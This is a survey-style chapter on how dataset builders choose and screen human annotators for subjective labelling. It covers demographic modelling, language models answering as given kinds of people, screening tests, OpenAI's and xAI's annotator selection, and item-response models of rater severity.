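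### Whether demographics add anything to individual labels

Orlikowski and colleagues tested whether adding information about people's demographic groups improves a model that already learns from each person's labels. Their 2023 experiment used 111,780 ratings by 5,002 people from the Kumar survey, about 22 per person. They started with the model by Davani and colleagues and added a layer for each group between the shared part and the individual outputs. All annotators aged 25 to 34, for example, shared a layer. In a third version, they shuffled people between groups at random, keeping the groups' relative sizes, to check whether any gain came only from making the model larger.

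| Annotators | Individual outputs only | With real groups | With shuffled groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 68.0 | 67.7 | 67.6 |
| Women | 62.2 | 62.3 | 62.4 |
| Non-binary people | 56.3 | 56.8 | 58.0 |

The figures are F1 scores out of 100. None of the differences was statistically significant, and the results for age, education and sexual orientation were similar. For most groups, the shuffled version had the highest average score.

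This is compatible with Gordon and colleagues' finding that demographic information helped a model that had no other information about the annotators, because Orlikowski and colleagues asked what groups add once the model has the individual's own labels. They also tested one trait at a time, so they could have missed effects that appear only when traits are combined, such as a difference between men with and without a degree.

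The 2025 study by Orlikowski and colleagues covers combinations. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to predict individual ratings in five datasets, on intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, the safety of chatbot conversations, and sentiment. Together these contained about 147,000 ratings by 2,614 people. The model saw one of four inputs:

- the text alone
- the text with the annotator's age, gender, race and education
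- the text with a number identifying the annotator
- the text with both the number and the traits

When the test used new texts but annotators the model had already seen, adding the traits improved the predictions somewhat. Adding the identifying number improved them much more, and the traits didn't help further once the model had that number. When the test used annotators the model hadn't seen, no added input meaningfully improved on the text alone. If the model had learned how older women with degrees tend to rate comments, for example, the traits should have helped it predict the ratings of a new annotator from that group.

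To find out why the traits had seemed to help, the researchers compared annotators whose combination of traits was unique in the data with annotators who shared a common combination. The largest improvements were for annotators with unique combinations, and the others showed no consistent gain. If only one annotator is an Asian woman in her sixties with a graduate degree, that description identifies her as well as an ID number would. The model had mostly learned about particular people, using the traits to identify them.

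The evidence is mixed. Fleisig and colleagues found in 2023 that adding demographic traits improved predictions of individual ratings, while adding annotator ID numbers made them worse than using the text alone. Orlikowski and colleagues suggest that the datasets and model designs may explain why the results differ. Their annotators were all in the United States, so their results may not hold across countries.

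Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, dispute the 2023 result more directly. They argue that the earlier model could not have learned much about anyone, because about 20 labels per person are too few to train a separate output for each annotator. Their own method converts each annotator's full profile, including education, politics, age, gender, race and sexuality, into a list of numbers. Training moves two lists closer together when the annotators give the same label to the same text, and further apart when they disagree. The model then combines an annotator's list with the text to predict the label.

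Zhang and Çöltekin's model scored an F1 of 0.725 on a hate speech dataset, compared with 0.608 for a model with separate outputs and 0.415 for one that saw only the text. But most of its advantage over the text-only model depended on which software they used to represent the text. With two alternatives, the text-only model scored about 0.70 and theirs about 0.71. On a toxicity dataset, its advantage with those alternatives was larger, about 0.03 to 0.04.

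They also split the data by text, so the same people could appear in both training and testing. From the numbers they report, nearly all the hate speech annotators in the test data were also in the training data, as were about two thirds of the toxicity annotators. The model could therefore have again used detailed profiles to identify individual annotators. Testing it on people absent from the training data would show whether it had learned anything general about their groups.

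Modelling individuals makes recruitment more important for a builder, because the model can represent only the people in the pool. So far, such models have not been able to predict from demographics how someone outside the pool would have answered.

### Language models that answer as a given kind of person

Sociodemographic prompting is meant to get around this limit. The builder describes a person to a language model, such as a Black woman with a college degree, and asks the model to rate a text as that person would. If this worked, a builder could fill any gap in the pool of labelers without recruiting anyone.

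Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, tested 23 openly available models on politeness, intimacy and offensiveness. They compared the spread of each model's ratings with the spread among real annotators from the group, because an average can hide disagreement. For example, one comment criticised politicians who tell women what to do with their bodies. Four men rated its offensiveness 2, 2, 3 and 3 on a scale from 1 to 5, and four women rated it 1, 1, 3 and 5. Both groups average 2.5, but the women disagreed far more.

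The similarity score for two sets of ratings on a five-point scale is:

s = 1 − D / 4

*D* is the smallest average distance that ratings would have to move along the scale to turn one set into the other. In the example, the women's ratings become the men's if two of them rise by one point and one falls by two. That is four points of movement for four people, so *D* is 1 and *s* is 0.75, compared with an *s* of 1 for identical sets.

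With no description of a person to answer as, all the models came closest to college-educated annotators, and nearly all came closer to white annotators than to Black or Asian ones. They matched men and women about equally well. Adding a description helped most base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. It made almost no difference on average for the instruction-trained models that people would normally use, though the match improved for some groups and worsened for others. On offensiveness, telling these models to answer as a Black person lowered their similarity to real Black annotators by 0.074, and the loss was 0.087 for Black women.

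The descriptions changed the models' ratings too much. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black annotators rated offensiveness 0.052 above the overall average, but describing the annotator as Black raised the models' ratings by 0.080. Women rated it 0.003 above average, but describing the annotator as a woman raised the models' ratings by 0.039. Asian annotators rated emails as less polite than others did, but describing the annotator as Asian raised the models' politeness ratings. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that the descriptions call up a stereotype of how a group reacts. The ecological fallacy applies a true group average to individuals, whereas these models often had the average wrong as well.

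Giving a model more demographic detail about an annotator doesn't reliably bring its labels closer to that annotator's. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim, 2026) tested every combination of up to nine traits on five small models. Agreement with real annotators was usually highest with one to three traits, or with none, and fell when the prompt included all nine. For toxicity, telling one model the annotator's LGBTQ status and political affiliation raised agreement (kappa) from 0.276 to 0.323. For politeness, adding race lowered another model's agreement from 0.349 to 0.252. The comparison partly favours short descriptions, because the researchers picked the best of many short combinations but had only one full set to test. A builder without real labels would not know which combination to pick.

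### Estimating a group's average

Language models do better at estimating what percentage of a group would find a comment toxic. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, asked models for this percentage instead of telling them to answer as a member of the group. They used 120 comments and took the true percentages from at least 50 members of each group, who had judged the comments themselves.

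A single person's judgement is a poor estimate of a group's average, even when it is sincere. If a share *p* of the group finds a comment toxic, the expected squared error from asking *k* random members is:

error = p(1 − p) / k

A model's expected squared error is its squared bias plus the variance of its answers, and the variance is usually small. Suppose 30% of women find a comment toxic. As an estimate of that share, one woman's yes or no has an expected squared error of 0.21, and the average of five women's answers has 0.042. A model that always says 50% is off by 20 percentage points, which is a squared error of 0.04, so it does about as well as five women. The average of fifty women's answers would have an expected squared error of 0.0042, about a tenth of the model's.

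For women's judgements, one estimate from a model was about as accurate as labels from three to five women. Models also estimated a group's percentage more accurately than individual members of that group did. Many datasets have only three to five labels per item in total, so these results are a serious argument for using models to estimate averages.

It is a weaker argument for replacing annotators. On a second dataset, about the safety of chatbot conversations, the error grew as groups became more specific, and it was generally larger for less common groups. People were better than most models at telling which comments non-binary people and men would judge differently. Amin and colleagues also accept the fairness argument that affected people may have a right to take part even where a model would be more accurate. A percentage also doesn't show which members of the group disagree or why,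 the information that supporters of the individual view most want to keep.

### Correcting a model's labels with a few human ones

Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026), in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, propose using people to correct the models. A language model first rates every text. The builder then collects a small number of human ratings at random and trains a second program to predict, from annotators' demographics, where the language model is most wrong. Further human ratings come disproportionately from those groups. In simplified form, the estimate for each group is:

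corrected average = average model rating + weighted average of (human rating − model rating)

The weights undo the uneven sampling. If the model's average rating is 2.0 and older people rate the texts they check 0.4 higher than the model does on average, the corrected average for older people is 2.4.

Mehrotra and colleagues tested how well GPT-5.2 could estimate each age group's average rating of offensiveness. They calculated a range for each average and counted how often it contained the true figure. It did so about 12% of the time with the model alone, only 13% when the model was told the annotator's demographics, and 53% when it was shown some rated examples. Correcting the model's estimates with human ratings raised this to 95%. For people aged 50 and over, the average error fell from 28 percentage points with a demographic description to about 5 with the correction, which used around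 26 ratings from that age group.

Nearly all of this improvement came from having any human ratings. Collecting them evenly gave an error of 5.6 points for the over-50s, compared with 5.2 when the program chose whom to ask. Across all age groups, collecting evenly was more accurate, with an error of 3.9 points against 6.0. A builder could therefore collect ratings evenly, which is simpler, and lose little accuracy. The method estimates group averages, so it can't supply the missing judgements of individuals, but the groups need not be demographic. Mehrotra and colleagues note that a builder could divide annotators by any characteristic along which their views differ, which could include having been harassed online or holding particular moral values.

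## The view that harmful perspectives should be kept out

Supporters of this view want to exclude annotators whose judgements would make a dataset less suitable for its purpose, even if those judgements are sincere. For this reason, in a hypothetical example from Díaz and colleagues, the builder of a tweet dataset wants to exclude people who take part in hateful online communities.

The case for excluding annotators with harmful views is easiest to make for hate speech. People who endorse hatred of a group will probably label hateful posts about that group as harmless, and a filter trained on their labels will let such posts through. Someone who wants annotators to mirror the population could object that this population includes bigots. Supporters of exclusion can reply that a hate speech filter exists to restrain these people, so it makes little sense to let them decide what it blocks.

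A few hostile annotators can change many labels. Suppose careful annotators call a certain kind of post toxic 70% of the time, and five of them vote on each post. The majority will call it toxic 84% of the time. If one of the five always says "not toxic", the figure falls to 65%, and if two do, it falls to 34%.

In preference data, scattered sabotage by a few annotators weakens what the model learns without reversing it. Suppose 80% of sincere annotators prefer one answer to another, so the best-fitting reward scores for the two differ by ln 4, or 1.39. If a tenth of annotators deliberately reverse their choices, the observed share falls to 74% and the gap to 1.05. The risk is greater if someone concentrates on one subject, such as immigration, and always picks the answer that favours their side. In one of the older preference datasets, 115 people made nearly 1,500 comparisons each on average,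 and nobody else judged the same prompts.

*RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of how developers train models on human preferences, warns that noisy feedback can significantly harm the final model. It cites a summarisation project whose shortcomings later researchers blamed on low-quality feedback. This evidence concerns poor work rather than people acting in bad faith.

### Racist beliefs and toxicity ratings

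*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) provides the best evidence that attitudes affect labels. The researchers recruited 641 Americans on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdwork platform, and showed them all the same 15 posts. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people, five were in African American English, and five contained swearwords that did not refer to any group. Annotators rated how offensive and how racist they personally found each post, then answered questions about their own attitudes.

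The researchers measured racist beliefs with questions from the Modern Racism Scale, an established questionnaire that covers denial of racial inequality and resentment of racial minorities. The table gives correlations, from −1 to 1, with ratings of the five anti-Black posts.

| Annotator's attitude | Rating as offensive | Rating as racist |
|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.51 | −0.57 |
| Belief that offensive speech should be unrestricted | −0.39 | −0.47 |
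| Conservative politics | −0.37 | −0.44 |
| Empathy | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Altruism | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Belief that hate speech harms its targets | 0.45 | 0.53 |

A correlation of −0.57 means that racist beliefs account for about a third of the variation in how racist people found these posts. The annotator's race mattered less. On average, Black annotators rated the posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness and white annotators rated them 3.59. The two groups did not differ significantly in how racist they found the posts.

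Sap and colleagues then ran a study closer to an ordinary labelling project. They had 173 people rate 571 posts, with two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black annotators rating each post. People with racist beliefs again rated anti-Black posts as less offensive and less racist, but the effects were much weaker (coefficients of −0.13 and −0.19 respectively). These coefficients are not directly comparable with the earlier correlations, and the researchers measured each attitude with a single question this time, which may have made differences harder to detect.

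Hostile annotators are more lenient toward some posts but harsher toward others. In the larger group, people with racist beliefs were slightly more likely to call posts in African American English racist (a correlation of 0.09). In the smaller group, conservatives gave higher racism ratings to posts in African American English that contained a reclaimed slur, an insult that members of the targeted group use among themselves without hostility. A builder therefore can't repair the labels by lowering the threshold for toxicity, because that would catch more harmless posts by Black writers along with more of the prejudiced posts.

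### Screening methods and the people they remove

Builders can look for harmful perspectives in several ways, and none of them tests for hostility alone.

| Screen | What the builder checks | Who else may fail | Which hostile people may pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention checks | Whether people follow an instruction to choose a particular answer | People who slip once or twice | Anyone who reads carefully |
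| Control items | Labels for items the builder regards as beyond dispute | People with a good reason to read those items differently | People who guess what the builder wants |
| Agreement with researchers | Labels for a sample that the researchers have also labelled | People who know something the researchers don't | People whose prejudices the researchers share |
| Agreement with other annotators | Labels compared with the rest of the pool | Anyone with a rare view | People whose hostility is common in the pool |
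| Attitude questionnaires | Stated beliefs | People who hold the belief but label well | People who lie |

Two exclusions from a project on German TikTok comments about immigration show how much the choice of screen matters. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reports that the researchers excluded one candidate for getting only two of three attention checks right, below the required 80%. They excluded another, who had passed the attention checks, for disagreeing with the others about whether comments portrayed immigrants negatively (an average kappa of 0.13). The second candidate was evidently reading the comments, but may have misunderstood the question or had a different view of what is negative, and the kappa doesn't show which. The remaining six also disagreed at times, and split four to two on one comment.

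Some researchers make annotators who fail quality checks redo the work instead of removing them. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) describes 36 annotators, three for each combination of language and country, who labelled tweets in chunks of 2,500. Each chunk contained four hidden checks, two of them taken from existing hate speech datasets, and annotators repeated the work until they had passed all four. This keeps scarce annotators in the pool, but it could teach them which answers the builder expects.

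Control items differ in who decides the right answer. *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (2023) used posts on which every earlier annotator from every country had agreed. It discarded all the work of anyone who failed any of four checks, two of which were control items of this kind. Choosing items this way protects annotators from the opinions of a small research team, but not from a mistake that all the earlier annotators made.

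*Multi3Hate* (2024), a multilingual hate speech dataset, screened annotators with three examples they had already seen at the start of the survey, each with an explanation of why it was or wasn't hateful. Annotators had to get two of the three right and pass one attention check. Someone who disagreed with the definition could still pass by remembering the explanations, so the test mostly measured whether people had read the instructions. This suits a dataset builder who wants to exclude careless annotators without judging their opinions.

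Attitude questionnaires are the most direct way to screen annotators. Sap and colleagues note that the builders of some hate speech datasets, including one of Sap's own, selected crowdworkers for their liberal ideology. But even in their larger study, attitudes predicted labels only imperfectly. Racist beliefs had a correlation of −0.57 with ratings of how racist the anti-Black posts were. If both follow a bell curve, about 31% of people with above-average scores for racist beliefs would still rate the posts as more racist than the average annotator did. Excluding everyone with an above-average score would remove these people too.

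### A test with five control items

An example with invented figures shows what a screen can do to a pool of annotators. A builder picks five control items and requires applicants to label all five as the builder did. Careful annotators agree with the builder on each item 95% of the time, and hostile ones 60%. A third group, the insiders, belong to a community that has reclaimed certain slurs. They sometimes read a control item as harmless, so they agree 85% of the time. If each answer is independent of the others, the chance of passing is:

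P(pass) = *a*^5

where *a* is the rate of agreement on one item. A more lenient builder could allow one miss:

P(pass) = *a*^5 + 5*a*^4(1 − *a*)

| Applicants | Agreement on each item | Pass if all five must match | Pass if one may differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 95% | 77% | 98% |
| Insiders | 85% | 44% | 84% |
| Hostile | 60% | 8% | 34% |

Suppose 1,000 people apply, of whom 850 are careful, 100 are insiders and 50 are hostile. The strict test rejects about 46 hostile people, 56 insiders and 192 careful annotators, so most of the people it removes are not hostile. The insiders' share of the pool falls from 10% to about 6%. Allowing one miss leaves their share at 9%, but lets in about 17 hostile people instead of 4.

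The builder can avoid much of this trade-off by choosing better items. If none of the five contains a reclaimed slur, the insiders should pass about as often as other careful annotators. The builder could find such problems by first showing the items to members of several communities. The test should also include some harmless posts, because an applicant who calls everything toxic would pass a test with only toxic posts. Posts in African American English would help reveal the opposite mistake that Sap and colleagues found.

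No choice of test items will reliably stop someone acting in bad faith. The 60% figure assumes that hostile applicants say what they think. Someone who wants to sabotage the dataset can give the expected answers during the test and start lying afterwards. Hidden control items throughout the job make this harder, but a saboteur could still answer honestly whenever a post looks like a test.

### How OpenAI chose its annotators in 2022

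OpenAI described an unusually detailed screening process for InstructGPT, an early model trained on human preferences. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the company found candidates through the freelance website Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. It assessed them in four ways:

- Candidates flagged sensitive text, and OpenAI measured how often they agreed with its researchers. "Sensitive" meant anything that could provoke strong negative feelings, including toxic, sexual, violent and political material.
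- They ranked several model answers to each of a set of prompts, and OpenAI again measured agreement with its researchers.
- They wrote their own answers to sensitive prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7.
- They said for which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech.

OpenAI aimed for at least 75% agreement on both flagging and ranking, and an average grade of 6 for the written answers. These were soft limits, and the researchers used their judgement to make the final choice from anonymised data. They could not hire by demographics "for legal reasons", so they included the question about cultural groups to give the team a wide range of knowledge. The other three criteria favoured people who judged text as the researchers did.

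The 75% agreement cutoff was demanding, since even the annotators OpenAI hired agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. A candidate whose true agreement rate with the researchers was exactly 75% would fall below the cutoff about half the time by chance.

Nineteen of the annotators answered an anonymous demographic survey. About 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and the numbers of men and women were fairly even. The team was international, but OpenAI had chosen its members partly because they agreed with its researchers about what was sensitive, which a demographic table would not show.

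*RLHF Deciphered* reports that comparing candidate annotators with experts and with one another became standard practice. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) describes a further step in which researchers pick "super raters", the annotators who performed best, for example by agreeing most with the researchers. Each such round of selection narrows the range of judgements in the pool.

### Why distance from the average is not prejudice

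As Fleisig and colleagues point out, an annotator whose labels are far from the average is biased in the statistical sense but not necessarily prejudiced. If *y*_ij is the rating that annotator *j* gives item *i*, and *m*_i is the average rating of that item, the annotator's statistical bias is:

bias of *j* = average over items of (*y*_ij − *m*_i)

The formula treats the average as the truth, which can mislead a builder who uses it to screen people.

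Suppose ten people rate a comment from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (very toxic). Eight outsiders misread it and give it a 3, while two members of the group under discussion recognise a friendly joke and give it a 0. The average is 2.4, so the two members are 2.4 points away from it and the outsiders only 0.6. If the dataset's builder drops every rater more than two points from the average, the two people who understood the comment are removed. The remaining eight all agree, so the dataset looks better although its label is now further from the truth.

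Filtering annotators by how often they agree with each other protects prejudiced people when they are in the majority. If eight of ten annotators share a prejudice, the two who don't will look biased. The filter removes rare views, whether they are hateful or well informed.

Filtering by agreement is an unreliable way to remove spam, meaning answers from people who click without reading. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) tests several common filters, including MACE and CrowdTruth, on subjective tasks. These filters flag unusual behaviour, but most spammers gave a similar spread of labels to good annotators. Spammers were often less random than other people, and the few whom the researchers could reliably identify tended to follow a fixed pattern, such as always choosing the same answer. Attempts to filter spammers out could remove sincere minority opinions instead.

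Better statistics can help distinguish spam from systematic disagreement. *NUTMEG* (2025) presents a model that does this by estimating separate labels for a majority and a minority. In simulations, it recovered both groups' labels although the minority had supplied only a quarter as much data, but it worked less well when very few minority annotators had labelled an item. Consistent bigots also disagree systematically, so even when a model like this shows that a group has a stable view of its own, the builder still has to decide whether to use it.

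### Who decides what is harmful

Critics of screening can say that "harmful" means whatever the builder dislikes. Academic researchers have mostly screened out racism and other bigotry, while Elon Musk's xAI has told its annotators to look for something quite different.

In February 2025, Business Insider described a training document that xAI gave to its "tutors", as it calls its annotators. The document told them to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture" in answers from the chatbot Grok. It defined wokeness as being "aware of and actively attentive to important societal facts and issues", especially racial and social justice, and said it had become "a breeding ground for bias". Tutors also received ten principles, such as being unbiased, upholding freedom of speech and not moralising, along with examples of good and bad answers.

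Many people across the political spectrum would accept some of the document's examples. It approved an answer saying that misgendering someone can be hurtful but does far less harm than nuclear war. It also praised an answer that described the "one-drop rule", which classified anyone with any African ancestry as Black, as antiquated and a tool of discrimination. Other examples were more clearly partisan. When asked whether someone can be racist against white people, Grok had said yes, then added that racism is often systemic and may affect marginalised groups differently. The document marked this as a violation because the answer should have been "a hard yes".

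Four workers told Business Insider that the training seemed to strongly favour right-wing beliefs, and one of them thought xAI had designed it to filter out left-leaning workers. Another worker, who had done similar jobs elsewhere, called it "very normal work". xAI did not respond to the outlet's request for comment. The document gave annotators instructions about answers and did not test their own beliefs.

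xAI's *Model Behavior Tutor* (2026), a job advertisement from January, lists identifying "subtle ideological capture" among the duties, next to spotting statistical fallacies and rhetorical tricks. The required qualifications are mostly skills. Applicants need published analytical work, a good record in forecasting or similar evidence of rigour, and the ability to make the best case for views they oppose. By June, Bloomberg's *Musk's xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026) put the number of experts on the training team in the hundreds, so xAI's understanding of "ideological capture" could influence a great many labels.

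A fair comparison should put the same questions to every builder, whatever its politics:

- Has the builder published its criterion?
- Does the criterion concern how well people do the task, or what they believe?
- Could someone with different politics pass by doing the task well?
- Is there evidence that the people it excludes would produce worse labels?

The hypothetical tweet dataset does fairly well. Its builder states the aim of the screen and tests people's labels instead of their beliefs, so a conservative who recognises the control tweets as toxic can pass. It would do better if the builder also published the tweets. Hiring only liberal crowdworkers does worse because it excludes conservatives who would have recognised hate speech, and Sap and colleagues' results show that politics only roughly predicts how someone will label.

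xAI's advertisement also does well on most of these questions, because its qualifications are public and a person of any politics could meet them. But it doesn't define "ideological capture". The training document does worse. It became public only through a news report, and its definition of wokeness describes attention to facts that the document itself calls important, so annotators cannot tell from the definition when such attention becomes bias. Left-leaning annotators could follow the rules, but they would have to mark down some statements that they believe to be true.

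Academic criteria can have the same fault. In *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory* (2022), Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues avoid the term "annotator bias" because hate speech often has no agreed true label, but they reject any sensitivity that reinforces "white supremacy and white fragility". "White fragility" refers to white people's defensive reactions to discussions of racism, and people disagree about where it begins, much as they do about "woke ideology". The researchers do state their position openly, and their reason is that the majority lacks the minority's experience of being a target.

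Critics are right that every such screen expresses the builder's values, but that doesn't make all screens equally arbitrary. Someone who cannot recognise a call for violence against a group cannot label hate speech properly, whatever their politics. But a person may disagree with a company about the causes of racial inequality and still be able to judge whether a chatbot's answer is clear, accurate and fair. The charge of arbitrariness is stronger when a criterion is vague, secret or only loosely related to the task.

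Outsiders often cannot make this comparison. Brent Mittelstadt, a data ethicist at the University of Oxford, told Business Insider in 2025 that little was known about how companies such as OpenAI and Meta train chatbots on polarising subjects. A company whose documents reach the press may therefore look more political than one whose documents stay private.

### Publishing the criterion and testing consistency

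Fleisig and colleagues want builders to say in advance how much disagreement they will accept. If the task is to label a painting of a bird, "painting" and "bird" are both reasonable answers, but "cat" is not. The limits are harder to set for hate speech, which makes it more important to write them down. They also ask builders to document every filter they apply to annotators and why they discard data. People excluded by a published criterion can challenge it if they think it is unfair, which publication alone doesn't prevent.

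A builder who mainly wants to remove careless people can show annotators some items twice and compare their answers, without deciding which label is right. The test needs many repeated items, because sincere people also change their minds. Suppose a sincere annotator gives the same answer 75% of the time, and someone who clicks at random between two labels does so 50% of the time. If the builder repeats two items and requires both to match, only 56% of sincere annotators pass, and so do 25% of random clickers. If the builder repeats 20 items and requires at least 13 matches, 90% of sincere annotators and 13% of random clickers pass.

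This consistency test will not catch spammers who always choose the same answer, so the builder also has to check that each person's labels vary. It also will not catch bigots who label consistently. To exclude them, the builder has to judge the content of their labels and defend that judgement.

### Correcting for an annotator's severity

A builder can estimate how strict each annotator is and adjust for it, instead of removing those who are unusually strict or lenient. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, did this with ratings that 11,143 crowdworkers gave to 50,070 comments. Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it separates the difficulty of a question from the ability of the person answering it.

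Annotators answered ten questions about each comment, such as whether it was disrespectful, dehumanised a group or called for violence. The model describes how they choose between two neighbouring answers to a question:

log(P_nijk / P_nij(k−1)) = θ_n − δ_i − α_j − τ_k

- P_nijk is the probability that annotator *j* gives comment *n* the answer *k* on question *i*, where higher answers mean more hateful.
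- θ_n is how hateful the comment is.
- δ_i is the difficulty of the question. Few comments call for genocide, so that question has a high difficulty.
- α_j is the annotator's severity. Despite the name, a higher value means that the person gives lower ratings for hatefulness.
- τ_k is how hard it is to reach answer *k* from the one below it.

Suppose θ_n − δ_i − τ_k equals 1 for a certain comment and answer. An annotator with a severity of 0 has a 73% chance of choosing the more hateful of the two answers, while an annotator with a severity of 2 has a 27% chance. The model attributes this difference to the annotators and gives the comment the same score, θ_n, whoever rated it.

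To compare people who rated different comments, the model needs some overlap in what they rated. Each crowdworker therefore rated 20 ordinary comments, which usually had four ratings each, and six comments from a common set, which had 500 to 1,200 ratings each.

This method doesn't require annotators to agree. Kennedy and colleagues expect stricter and more lenient people to give different ratings, and ask only that each person interpret the questions consistently. They point out that annotators may agree closely because they share a bias. *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus* (2022) explains that a model can also take an annotator's strictness as an input and predict how a stricter or more lenient person would rate a comment. Whoever uses the model must then choose how strict it should be.

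Kennedy and colleagues removed almost a third of their annotators. They excluded people whose answers were much more or much less random than the model predicted, who rarely noticed that a comment mentioned any group, or who finished in a suspicious amount of time. They also excluded the strictest and most lenient annotators, even though their method could adjust for differences in strictness.

A single severity score also fails to describe people who are strict about some groups and lenient about others. An annotator who excuses attacks on Black people but finds racism in harmless posts by Black writers could receive an average score, because the two errors cancel out. To allow for such differences, Sachdeva and colleagues added a term for each combination of annotator and targeted group:

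log(P_nijkm / P_nij(k−1)m) = θ_n − δ_i − α_j − τ_k + β_jm

If β_jm is positive, annotator *j* gives higher ratings than usual to comments about group *m*. But each person rated only 26 comments, so most of these estimates were too uncertain to show that an individual treated the groups differently. The extra term also doesn't help if nearly everyone underrates attacks on a group, because the model will then rate those comments as less hateful.

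Sometimes people differ in what they count as racist, as well as in how strict they are. Cucco, Fontanella and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Multi-Rater Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT*, had ten annotators label the same 3,000 comments about immigration. One called 379 of them racist and another 1,575. All ten agreed that a comment was racist in only 5.2% of cases. The researchers' model sorted the annotators into two groups and gave each comment two scores, one for how racist it was by each group's standard. The two scores had a correlation of 0.60, but the groups differed systematically, and disagreement was concentrated on politically charged language.

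Adjusting everyone's ratings to the same severity would have hidden this difference, and a filter based on agreement might have removed the smaller group. With a separate score for each group, the builder can see which comments' scores depend on which group is chosen. The builder still needs a reason to prefer one group's standard, and can publish that reason with both sets of scores.

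## How much do labels depend on who the annotator is?

The five views on choosing annotators rest partly on different assumptions about how much an annotator's background affects the labels. Researchers have tested these assumptions by asking many people with known backgrounds to label the same items. Individuals' labels differ a great deal, but any one demographic trait accounts for only a few percent of the variation. That effect can still be enough to decide a label when annotators are closely divided.

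### Datasets built to compare groups

Three to five labels per item are too few to compare groups on that item, so some researchers have built datasets with many more. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) contains judgements of whether chatbot conversations were safe. *D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) reports how offensive people in 21 countries found online comments. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023) compares several kinds of task using a dataset called POPQUORN, which has fewer labels per item than the other two.

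| Dataset | Items | Annotators | Labels per item | Traits recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES-990 | 990 conversations | 173 in the US and India | 60 to 70 | Country, gender, age, race |
| DICES-350 | 350 conversations | 123 in the US | 123 (104 after quality checks) | Gender, age, race |
| D3CODE | 4,554 comments | 4,309 in 21 countries | At least 24 | Country, gender, age, social status, moral values |
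| POPQUORN | 7,647 texts in four tasks | 1,484 in the US | 1.6 to 8.7, depending on the task | Gender, age, race, education |

The conversations in DICES came from people trying to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. For DICES-350, annotators answered 16 questions about each conversation, on subjects such as harm, bias and misinformation, and a single "yes" counted as a judgement that the conversation was unsafe. Every annotator judged all 350 conversations, so differences between groups cannot come from one group seeing worse material.

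Racial groups in DICES-350 differed in how much their members agreed with one another. Latino annotators agreed most by one measure, and white annotators by two others. A larger contrast, unrelated to demographics, was between the crowd and Google's in-house safety experts. The experts disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34% of the conversations, and in nearly all of these cases the expert saw a danger that the majority did not. Some of this gap comes from majority voting, since a conversation counts as safe even if 40% of annotators find it unsafe.

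### Differences between countries and regions

The D3CODE annotators came from eight world regions, and at least three people from each region rated every comment. Davani and colleagues chose comments because they were likely to cause disagreement. Earlier annotators had disagreed about half of them, and another 40% mentioned a group defined by gender, sexual orientation or religion. People therefore probably disagree less about ordinary comments than the dataset suggests.

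*Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2023), a companion study of the same annotators, found that average ratings on a five-point scale starting at 0 ranged from 0.80 in Oceania and in the region covering China and its neighbours to 1.19 in the Arab countries. Of the 28 pairs of regions, 25 differed significantly, but with roughly 150,000 ratings, even a small difference is statistically significant. Region accounted for only 0.7% of the variation in ratings and country for 2.9%, compared with 39.5% for differences between individuals.

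Half the annotators received a one-sentence definition of extremely offensive language. Regional differences were somewhat smaller among them but did not disappear. This fits Röttger and colleagues' finding that a short definition does little to make people agree.

People from the same region also agreed with each other only slightly more than with people from other regions. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, Davani and colleagues measured agreement of 0.14 among North Americans and 0.11 between North Americans and everyone else. In the region that includes China, the two figures were the same.

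Individual examples of regional disagreement can mislead. One comment blamed feminism for the presence of transgender athletes. A majority found it offensive in four regions, including North America and Latin America, and inoffensive in the other four, including Western Europe. But a regional majority here may be two people out of three. If people everywhere were evenly divided about a comment, the eight regional majorities would split four against four 27% of the time by chance.

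The same problem affects a broader finding. Davani and colleagues report that regions disagreed most about comments that mention social groups. The average spread between regional majorities was 0.47 for these comments and 0.41 for the other disputed comments. If the majorities are yes-or-no votes, eight coin tosses would produce an average spread of about 0.46. Comments that mention social groups may therefore divide people within every region more than they divide one region from another.

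### Which traits matter for which tasks

POPQUORN allows a comparison between tasks. Its annotators came from samples that matched the US population by sex, age and race. Some rated how offensive Reddit comments were, some rated how polite work emails were, some answered questions about a passage, and some rewrote emails to make them more polite. The table shows how far selected groups differed, on average, from a comparison group that judged the same kind of text.

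| Comparison | Offensiveness (1 to 5) | Politeness (1 to 5) | Reading score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women with men | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.04 | −0.03 |
| Black with Asian annotators | 0.18 | 0.19 | −0.09 |
| White with Asian annotators | −0.10 | 0.06 | −0.06 |
| Aged 60–64 with aged 18–25 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.00 (not significant) |
| Graduate degree with high school | 0.05 (not significant) | −0.14 | 0.06 |

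Ratings of both politeness and offensiveness varied with the annotator's age. Education made a difference for politeness but not clearly for offensiveness, and men and women gave almost the same average offensiveness ratings. Balancing the annotator pool by gender alone would therefore have had little effect on the offensiveness ratings, and it would have left the mix of ages to chance.

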